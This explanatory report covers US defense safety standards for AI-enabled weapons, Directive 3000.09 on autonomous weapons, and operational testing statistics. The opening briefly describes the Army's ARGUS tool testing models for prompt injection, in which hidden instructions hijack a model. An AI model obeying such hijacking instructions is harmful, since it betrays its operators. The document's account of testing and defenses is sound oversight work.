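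The Army is trying something comparable with language models. Its ARGUS tool runs more than 1,000 tests for problems such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, according to the US Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026). In "enforce mode" the tool can also block malicious prompts and outputs. This kind of filtering is harder than the zone checker's task because harmful text has no exact boundary like the coordinates of a closed zone.

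The method starts to fail at **design analysis**. In ordinary software, engineers trace each safety requirement to the module that carries it out. This exposes requirements that no module meets, and modules without a requirement, which may be doing something nobody asked for. A neural network has no module for staying out of firing zones, because training spreads what the network learns across its weights. Engineers can trace the requirement to the network as a whole, but they learn nothing from doing so. They can still usefully examine the choice of algorithm, the training data and the training objective, although this explains how the model came about rather than how it works.

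**Code analysis** fares worst. One technique for safety-critical code is modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an interlock releases a bomb only if the aircraft is airborne and the pilot has pressed the button. Three tests are enough to check that the bomb releases when both conditions hold and stays put when either one fails. The code that runs a neural network consists mostly of repeated multiplications and additions, with few decisions for testers to cover. Such tests could pass even if someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers. Engineers should still review the code that trains and runs the model, because a bug there can ruin it, but they would learn almost nothing about what the model will do from reviewing its weights one by one.

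Engineers also cannot make up for this by testing every input. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that such testing would take too much computing time for almost any learned system, even a small one. There are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 10<sup>308</sup>.

**Safety-specific testing** remains possible. Testers can feed the agent corrupted maps or values outside the expected range, or cut off a sensor, and see what happens. Retraining a network could change any of its behavior, so testers would need to repeat the full set of tests after each update. With an ordinary program, they can sometimes retest only the changed module and its connections.

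By this count, a learned model can meet the requirements for index 4 and most of those for index 3. It can meet those for index 2 only under a generous interpretation of design analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded in 2021 that completing all the index 1 tasks on a machine learning function would "likely be impossible".

The missing tasks make the risk High, but a sufficiently senior official can accept a High risk, so the standard does not ban the model. The program manager can either pay for the missing work or seek acceptance of the risk, but only acceptance remains if no amount of money would buy the analysis. The risk level is the same whether a program tried and failed to analyze its model or skipped the analysis to save money.

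Leveson argues that in most software-related accidents the software does what its designers intended. If she is right, a conventional program may lose little safety without code analysis, and good hazard analysis and a good architecture matter more. A neural network is different because its designers don't decide in detail what it should do. They choose examples and an objective, and the network may learn something they never intended. Code analysis can't find this because it is in the weights.

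### What military safety engineers have proposed

Nagy and Sivapragasam based their proposals on an imaginary system in which two robots must deliver hazardous packages to one person at the same moment. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap, and the recipient will not wait for the second package. The robots seem to represent missiles, though the engineers never call them that.

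The engineers first label a function an "AI Type" if developers build it from approximate data, such as simulations, or from samples that do not cover every case. Developers must then explain why conventional code would not suffice and why the function needs autonomy. They should also look for a human or a conventional device that could act as a check. If none exists, they must document the model's weaknesses, where its training data came from, and whether outsiders will review the data. Further questions cover corrupted inputs and how well the data match the conditions of use. The main aim is to move software that could cause a catastrophe into category 3. The engineers generally think learned functions "need to be avoided in critical functions".

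This is sensible advice, but moving to category 3 solves only part of the problem. The index for a catastrophic hazard goes from 1 to 2, which removes the code analysis but leaves the design analysis. Many of the new tasks are also questions without a pass mark. One is whether there is confidence that extra training data will represent the effects of corruption, and a hopeful developer could answer yes. The engineers had finished analyzing the imaginary system's design but were still building it when they published, so they had no results showing that the questions catch faults. A program that rents a commercial model would have trouble answering the questions about training data, because the company holds the data.

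*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a later, longer list of 14 level-of-rigor tasks that Nagy drew up for AI. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Nagy's *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022) assigns between four and nine of them to each stage. Nagy puts the first nine into an AI development plan, which the government can require a contractor to deliver.

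The Air Force was more cautious about aircraft, which must also pass a separate airworthiness review. *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (US Air Force, 2022), a two-page advisory, covers every aircraft the service owns, leases or operates. It warns that learned functions typically do not meet all of the service's expectations for checking safety-critical software. It says programs that use them may need special architectures and tailored criteria, and should consult the service's airworthiness experts early. The advisory neither forbids learned functions nor sets out the tailored criteria, so what a program must show depends heavily on those consultations. The Air Force has since replaced the handbook behind the advisory. *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026) reports that the new edition separates the checks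 a program needs before flight testing from those that can wait.

A third effort concerns unmanned vehicles. The department's 2007 safety guide for them assumed software that moves between pre-programmed states in a set order. Demmick, a Navy safety official, listed six critical gaps in that guide in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (2016). The guide allowed autonomous systems to take over any function and did not require a human in the loop at any level. It also lacked guidance on analyzing AI and on verifying autonomous functions beyond the existing levels of rigor. Demmick wanted systems that could detect their own anomalies and try something else if their first response failed. He cited the mid-air collision at Überlingen, where two aircraft both descended to avoid each other.

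*Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018) reports that the update had by then "filled critical gaps" in AI, autonomy and verification. The finished guide, dated August 2021, gives program managers principles for running a program and for designing and operating a vehicle. But in the department's announcement of the guide, *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022), Chris DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, said that safety and testing techniques "will need to advance" before engineers could assess such systems. Both statements can be true, because a guide can require a vehicle to respond safely to anomalies before anyone knows how to verify that a learned system will do so. The department's 2025 testing guidebook still lists black-box AI, whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown,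 among the unsolved difficulties.

### The slow road to 882F

The Air Force, which maintains MIL-STD-882 for the whole department, tried to deal with AI in the standard itself. Green reports that its Materiel Command drafted an 882F in January 2021. The cover letter called 882E "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI, and said engineers could no longer assume that software was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The draft named some AI safety tasks for contractors. It was also meant to include an AI criticality matrix and index, to match the two software tables, but the drafters had finished neither.

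In February 2021 the department's standards officials decided to create a joint working group, whose charter followed in September. The group could recommend revising 882E, replacing it with an industry standard, or combining the two. Hales recounts that the group rejected its one industry candidate. Because federal law favors non-government standards where they are practical, the officials above the group then told it to ask standards bodies whether they could produce a suitable one, and to list the faults in 882E.

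Engineers began the list in May 2023 and expected to need two or three months. According to the Department of Defense, the 62 gaps they listed were still going through review meetings between August and October 2024. The October briefing gives the number of gaps without describing them, so it doesn't show where AI ranks, though the department's AI office does have a place in the working group. The request to standards bodies had not yet gone out. The Air Force would prepare an 882F only if the working group recommended a revision and a standards council approved it.

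As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the department has issued an 882F. In June, GlobalSpec's catalogue still listed the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the active and most current version. None of the edits that Hales lists in Change 1 alter the software tables, which therefore date from 2012.

Practice has changed a little faster than the standard. *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) presents new training for safety engineers. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, 2018) gives programs detailed guidance on the existing software tasks. The same authorities run a technical review panel, and *Developing a Software System for the Department of War* (Mutuel, 2026) was a half-day session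 at an August 2026 conference on what developers can expect from it. A program can adopt AI-specific tasks such as Nagy's before 882F is issued, but it has to write them into its own contract.

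## What does the directive on autonomous weapons require, and what does it leave out?

Under MIL-STD-882, a single acquisition official can accept even a High risk if the user representative concurs. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about some weapons that choose their own targets. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before the military develops it, and three must approve it again before troops use it.

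Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, replaced it with a new *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which keeps most of the policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

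Neither version bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop, although defense officials have claimed otherwise. In 2021 a colonel who worked on defenses against drones said that policy required a person to authorize each engagement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, a defense official still cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

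The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon. This judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander might therefore meet the requirement by studying an area and sending in a weapon for 30 minutes, without seeing what it hits. This flexibility lets one rule cover both missile defenses and drones, but it makes violations hard to identify.

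### How officials classify a weapon

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot, and home in on the target.

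A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. An operator who sends a drone to destroy one column on a road is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead orders the drone to destroy any tank of a certain model, and the drone picks which ones, the weapon is autonomous.

The directive's definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets, but semi-autonomous if it "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected, so one drone can fit both descriptions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike.

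Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the new version in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre 2023). He points out that a weapon with an autonomous mode now needs senior review even if crews normally use another mode. But the difference between two classes of weapon may still depend on a software setting and a unit's orders, which are easier to change than hardware. Combatant commanders, who direct military operations, are responsible for preventing unapproved changes of this kind.

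### Three signatures, twice

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. All three must approve before the military may proceed. This is a stronger check than the one in MIL-STD-882, where every signing official is responsible for buying weapons. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports the reviewers.

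| Subject | Before formal development, reviewers verify that | Before fielding, reviewers verify that |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits | The weapon will finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
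| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, a clear interface and a way to switch functions off |
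| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full-scale engineering, in the largest programs, and after a preliminary design review in others. Researchers can therefore build and try out early prototypes without senior approval. Fielding means any operational use, however the military acquired the weapon, so using a prototype in war requires approval even if experimenting with it in a laboratory did not.

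An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. Scharre calls this requirement, added in 2023, "particularly consequential". The algorithms must differ "substantially" to require new reviews, but the directive contains no measure of how much retraining of a learned model would meet that standard.

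### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment rather than people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

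Weapons that are exempt from review must still follow the directive's rules on design and testing. Programs must record why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. According to Scharre, no step in the acquisition process before 2023 required a program to check whether it needed a review.

Hicks's version of the directive added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. This exemption is looser than the one for crewed ships because, as Scharre notes, it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change makes it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot, provided the robot protects uncrewed vehicles and shoots only at equipment.

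In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the reviews, and with them the three-person veto, at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and lists no substitute safeguards. The 2012 version did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to review each weapon's legality.

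Outsiders can't tell how often the reviews have stopped a weapon. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has more access, because laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require the department to notify Congress of waivers and to report each year, through 2029, on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons.

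### What testers must do

The testing rules cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the military buys them. Tests must show how a weapon performs in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change tactics in response. For instance, if a drone's camera mistakes a plywood truck for a real one, the team playing the enemy should be free to build more plywood trucks.

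Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive's 2012 version explained this as behavior that results when complex surroundings affect a system. Testers can't write a specific test for behavior they haven't anticipated, so they have to vary the conditions widely and watch for surprises. The directive doesn't specify how many conditions to try or how long to keep looking.

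The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre considers a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will behave well in war. The directive sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence, and it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds.

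After a weapon's first operational test, engineers must retest it whenever its software changes, to confirm that the change hasn't degraded any critical safety feature. They must also look for new "operating states", each a variable or list of variables that describes the system's status. A state transition matrix shows which states can lead to which others.

Suppose a gun has four states: safe, searching, tracking and firing. Its matrix is a four-by-four grid with 16 entries, which show that the gun may go from tracking to firing but not from safe to firing. If an update adds a fifth state for tracking two targets at once, testers can study that state and check the nine entries it adds to the grid. The 2012 directive required tests of every new or revised state, and let the operational test office decide whether a change to the matrix required a new test of the whole system. The 2023 version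 keeps the second rule and also gives the office discretion over the tests of new and revised states.

This works because engineers can list the gun's states and each state largely determines what the gun will do next. No one could list a language model's states, let alone test each one, because the model's behavior depends on all the text it has received. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 50,000<sup>1,000</sup> possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, or about 10<sup>4,699</sup>. Each input puts the model in a different state, and retraining may change what it does in any of them.

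Engineers could define broader states, such as "planning a route" or "controlling a drone", and test those. This would be useful for the conventional software around the model, which might require a password to switch from planning to controlling. But within the planning state, two slightly different requests could still produce opposite plans. The rule loses most of its value when knowing a system's state doesn't help testers predict its behavior.

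The directive also creates a tension between safety and speed. The Congressional Research Service interprets it as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a weapon's operating state, but testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI weapon on new data. Both requirements make sense, because an army that discovers a new decoy needs a quick fix, and that fix may introduce a new fault. The operational test office has to decide how much retesting each fix needs.

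### Accepting some failures

The directive defines failure broadly. A system fails if it can't perform as its users or designers intended, whether because of malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys or unexpected situations on the battlefield, among other causes. This definition suits learned models fairly well. If a network learns to recognize enemy trucks by the mud on them and then attacks a muddy ambulance, it has failed even though every line of code ran correctly.

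Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The text specifically rejects reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging, since a gun that never fires won't shoot down a friendly aircraft but won't stop a missile either. Suppose a ship's gun has a cautious setting that stops 80 of every 100 missiles and fires on one in 10,000 friendly aircraft, and a bolder setting that stops 95 and fires on one in 1,000. The better setting depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft the ship is likely to meet.

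Any weapon involves this trade-off, but the directive, like MIL-STD-882, gives "acceptable" no fixed meaning. It requires officials to consider the risk but doesn't limit how much they may accept.

### Four systems

The table applies the 2023 text to four systems, each in two uses.

| System and use | Does the directive apply? | Are senior reviews required? |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that strikes a truck chosen by an operator | Yes | No |
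| Loitering munition that hunts for any enemy radar | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor can stop it | Yes | No |
| The same gun, choosing swimmers as targets | Yes | Yes |
| Model that recommends targets as part of a weapon system, with an operator choosing | Yes | No |
| The same model as a separate planning tool | Probably not | No |
| Frontier model that carries out cyberattacks | No | No |
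| Frontier model that helps with research | No | No |

A loitering munition is a drone that can circle over an area before diving into a target. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous because an operator picked the target, even though the drone kept pursuing it after losing contact with the operator. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks radars by itself. An American equivalent would need both of the directive's reviews because "enemy radars" is a class of targets rather than a specific group, and because no exemption covers a lethal weapon that goes out to attack.

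Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends drones to attack a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The operator selected those tanks, but if the drones can't tell them from other tanks nearby, the drones are selecting targets by type, and the attack has become autonomous even though no one changed a setting.

A ship's defensive gun may have to react to several missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. The directive exempts it from the senior reviews if it targets only equipment and a sailor can intervene. The sailor must be able to do so before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur, but the directive sets no minimum time for the sailor to react. The 2012 version required senior approval for the same gun on an uncrewed boat, but the current version doesn't.

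It is hard to tell whether the directive covers a model that recommends targets, because it excludes systems that aren't weapon systems but relies on a separate defense dictionary to define "weapon system." If a platform like Maven counts as part of a weapon system, it is semi-autonomous as long as operators select the targets. The testing rules then apply, but the platform doesn't need approval from the three senior officials. If it counts as separate planning software, the directive doesn't apply at all.

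The directive requires an operator to control the choice of target but does not require any independent way to check that choice, which is a large gap. Early in the war with Iran, the US military mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. The report does not establish that an AI model caused the mistake, but the strike shows how an operator can approve a target and still depend entirely on bad information, as Danzig warned.

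The directive's reviews and tests don't apply to a frontier model used for research or cyber operations, though other laws and policies may. Research software isn't a weapon system, and the directive excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". If officers let the same model choose targets and send armed drones to attack them, the combined system would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and need both reviews.

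The directive applies to a model only if it is connected to a weapon, however capable or dangerous the model may otherwise be. A government laboratory could therefore train the world's most powerful general-purpose model without triggering either review.

### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The new text must be consistent with the memorandum's broader policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" as well as making AI reliable and controllable.

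In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the revision should cover the software that selects targets and directs drones, because lethal decisions increasingly happen there. Their definition would include any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It would make clear that the directive covers software that commands weapons by itself. It might not cover today's Maven, because people still approve its targets, and it would leave out most research models.

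Just Security recommends tightening the existing definitions rather than adding new ones. It asks the department to explain how closely an operator must define a target group and to decide where "agentic warfare" fits among them. Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, uses that term for agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. The example of the scattered tanks shows that the first request is reasonable, although the existing glossary already rules out general classes of target. The second request matters more for frontier models, because an agent could influence a strike at many points without formally selecting the target.

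Bondar and Mande also make a case for moving faster. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, and a drone that can't act alone may then be useless. They warn that Russia is learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine while the United States deliberates, and write that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Their evidence on Russia is uneven, since they report both that it is fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone. They mainly propose experimenting during training and exercises. The directive already allows this, because exercises and experiments don't count as fielding. Their argument is therefore a stronger case for more experiments and quicker reviews than for fewer safeguards.

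Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, worries that haste will put American troops in danger. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including strikes based on AI targeting recommendations. He also asked about harm to civilians in countries that host US forces. He warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing these civilians so that the host country would restrict American access to its bases. Gallego requested answers by June 26. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

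Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, is less concerned. He told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum and that policy should adapt as technology does. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to value reliable weapons, but he wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

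The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill, finished in June 2026, would put the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Defense officials could then no longer abolish the reviews simply by reissuing the directive. The bill would also require weapons to record how they select targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Current law requires the Defense Department only to tell Congress about a change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.

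As of early December 2026, three months after the President's deadline, there is no public sign of a new directive. Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use more of the weapons the directive covers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 plan calls for a new command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The command's mission includes rapidly building uncrewed weapons. The 2023 directive is still the latest public version of the rules for approving them.

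## How does operational testing work, and how much can a test prove?

The operational test office (DOT&E) has a stronger legal basis than Directive 3000.09 because only Congress can change the laws that define the office's powers.

### Why Congress created the office

GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study by Congress's auditors, links the office's creation in 1983 to reports that conflicts of interest among weapons-buying officials had led to weak tests and to weapons that performed poorly once troops had them. Accounts differ on which weapons did most to persuade Congress. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a watchdog group's fact sheet, names the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) names the Bradley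 Fighting Vehicle, which POGO instead connects to a later law on testing vehicles against live fire.

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun that the Army wanted for protecting troops near the front from helicopters and attack aircraft. A computer aimed its twin 40-millimeter guns using radar. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes a plan to field the gun in six and a half years, mainly by combining proven parts on an existing tank chassis and putting off much of the testing until after production began. Few officials outside the project could see how development was going. The contract offered fixed prices for three batches if the Army ordered them by certain dates, whether or not the gun worked by then. The Army ordered 146 guns in the first two batches.

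In September 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put off further production until the Army had tested the gun realistically. The Army ran the tests the following spring, and the new office, DOT&E, monitored them. Its first director, Jack Krings, concluded that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat". Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion, according to Time.

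The Army decided to produce the gun before the 1983 law took effect, so the officials in charge did not learn how it would perform in realistic combat until its fourth year of production.

### What the law requires

Factories usually build a new weapon in small numbers at first. This stage, called low-rate initial production, supplies units for testing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the department can't take a major weapon beyond that stage until it has completed operational testing and the director of DOT&E has reported on the results. Other provisions protect the test itself:

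- Testing can't begin until the director approves the plan and its funding in writing.
- The director decides how many units the military must buy for the test.
- The contractor's employees can't take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance.
- Companies that helped develop the weapon can't help set the criteria for judging it.
- Computer modeling, simulation and reviews of documents are not enough without a field test.

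The director must report whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress's defense committees receive the same report as the Secretary of Defense, who may attach comments but can't edit it.

The President appoints the director, who must be a civilian, with the Senate's consent. The President can also remove the director but must tell Congress why. The director can speak to the Secretary without anyone's permission and see any test record in the department. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of the current law, includes a 2025 amendment that requires the director to make sure testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. The law still makes the director and staff independent of the officials who buy weapons, though a secretary who wants to move quickly might cite the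 amendment.

The department must wait for DOT&E's report before full-rate production, but it can then go ahead whatever the report concludes. GAO found three cases in which it went ahead despite poor test results. DOT&E had judged the M1A2 tank unreliable and unsafe, partly because its turret moved without a command and its machine gun fired by accident. Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria. The C-17 transport had failed to show that it could drop a brigade of paratroopers as planned, because turbulence behind one aircraft could collapse the parachutes of soldiers jumping from another.

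An unfavorable report can still force repairs. The Army called further tests of the M1A2 tank unnecessary, but DOT&E persuaded the Secretary to order them. When the turret moved by itself again in 1995, the Army halted the tests and changed the design. By the end of another round of testing, the faults were gone.

The military can also use a weapon in combat before its test report exists, but the director must then report as soon as practicable afterward. The ban on full-rate production covers only major weapon systems. The director can require approved test plans and reports for other acquisition programs by designating them, but test officials said in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some requirements. An AI model trained for research would probably fall outside the ban. Even if the ban applied, limiting factory output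 would do little to restrain software, because anyone with access can copy it.

### One test, from plan to report

The Sergeant York's final operational test, which ran from April to June 1985, followed the sequence that testers still use.

**The mission.** Planners start with what the weapon is supposed to achieve in battle. The Army's training command decided to judge the Sergeant York gun by how many friendly forces survived. Losses to air attack had to be 27 to 36 percent lower than when an older gun, the Vulcan, protected the same force. Programs today put such criteria in a master plan for all their testing, which DOT&E must approve, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015).

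The law calls for "typical military users", so when the Air Force tested a new radar for its AWACS surveillance planes, DOT&E excluded the people who had flown the engineering tests and insisted on an ordinary mix of crew members.

Pilots playing Soviet helicopter crews attacked the force that the Sergeant York gun was defending. They could hover up to six kilometers away, but the gun could reach only four.

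**The trials.** The Army completed 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. Four groups then evaluated the results:

| Evaluators | What they relied on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The Army center that ran experiments | Mainly more than 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| The Army's operational test agency | The trials, minus those in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat | Met the criterion, but spent too much time under repair |
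| The office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to fix |
| DOT&E | The same data as the Army | A marginal improvement, ineffective and unsuitable |

The Army's assessment became more favorable as the results moved up its hierarchy. The department told GAO that the later evaluators had more complete data. That may be true, but DOT&E reviewed the same data and still disagreed.

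DOT&E judges a weapon's *effectiveness* by whether ordinary troops can accomplish their mission with it. The Sergeant York gun fell short because helicopters beyond its range inflicted heavy losses on the force it was guarding. *Suitability* covers whether troops can keep the weapon working and use it safely in the field. The gun had to be available 90 percent of the time but was available 64 percent at best, or an estimated 33 percent once the evaluators counted waits for supplies and paperwork. *Survivability* concerns whether the weapon and its crew can withstand attack. The gun's auxiliary power unit gave off heat that an infrared missile could follow, according to Time.

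Weinberger received the evaluations in late August and accepted the one from DOT&E. Under current law, the defense committees in Congress would also have to receive the director's report before the department could decide on full-rate production.

### Passing the specification and failing the mission

The Sergeant York had done fairly well in its last developmental test, which ended in May 1985. It met or exceeded 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested, though Army evaluators thought seven of the 22 it missed were particularly significant. For instance, the power system for the turret and guns ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260, but repairing it would not have enabled the gun to hit a helicopter two kilometers beyond its range.

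Army leaders thought it was unfair to test the gun against helicopters six kilometers away. Under Secretary James Ambrose told Stars and Stripes (1985) that the threat was largely theoretical, because Soviet pilots could not hit targets from that distance in battle, especially in Europe, with its hills and frequent clouds. Pentagon officials overruled the Army. Ambrose had a point, since the result of an operational test depends on assumptions about the enemy that the test can't check. But his objection doesn't explain why the gun was so often out of service.

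The Javelin, a shoulder-fired antitank missile, is a simpler example. By 1997 the Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's first operational test. It argued that passing technical tests was enough to show that the new version was ready for combat. DOT&E insisted on another operational test and required troops to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, which the engineers' tests had apparently not included. Some missiles stayed in their tubes when the gunners pulled the trigger because the wiring around a restraining pin was badly designed, and the Army had to replace it.

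Typical users can also surprise designers in a good way. During tests of the AH-64D Apache helicopter, crews made over half of their attacks with a technique that let them take cover as soon as they detected a target. The technique had barely featured in the Army's planned tactics and had received little, if any, developmental testing. The Army's own report left out this pattern, but DOT&E found it in the data, and the Army scheduled more missile firings to find out how well the technique worked.

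### The arithmetic of rare failures

The Javelin's fault and the Sergeant York's poor availability were common enough to show up within a few dozen trials. A rare failure may not appear in that many, and testers can calculate how little a test without failures proves about rare ones.

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction *p* of its trials, and one trial's result has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through a single trial is 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting through *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers want to run enough trials that a weapon with an unacceptable failure rate would have no more than a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

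(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer, 300.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time for half-hour trials, day and night |
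|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 62 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 171 years |

The last row is MIL-STD-882E's sample threshold for letting a program manager accept a potentially fatal risk. Operational tests have far fewer trials than it would take to show that a system meets that threshold. Even if the Sergeant York had performed perfectly in all 51 trials, the Army could have ruled out only failure rates above about 5.7 percent.

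"95 percent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 100 or worse, at least 95 percent of such tests would catch a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the weapon is safe enough. A clean record can also miss rarer faults, since a fault that occurs once in 1,000 trials has about a 74 percent chance of not appearing in any of the 299 trials. If the weapon fails once, the testers need 473 trials in total to support the same claim about a 1-in-100 rate.

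The formula also depends on assumptions that are hard to satisfy in the field:

- **The trials must be independent.** Suppose testers run 23 trials a day for 13 days, which makes 299, but the weapon fails only in certain weather and the weather never changes during a day. They really have 13 independent trials, and a clean record rules out only failure rates above about 21 percent.
- **The weapon must stay the same.** After the Javelin's 50 design changes, a clean record for the old version would have said little about the new one.
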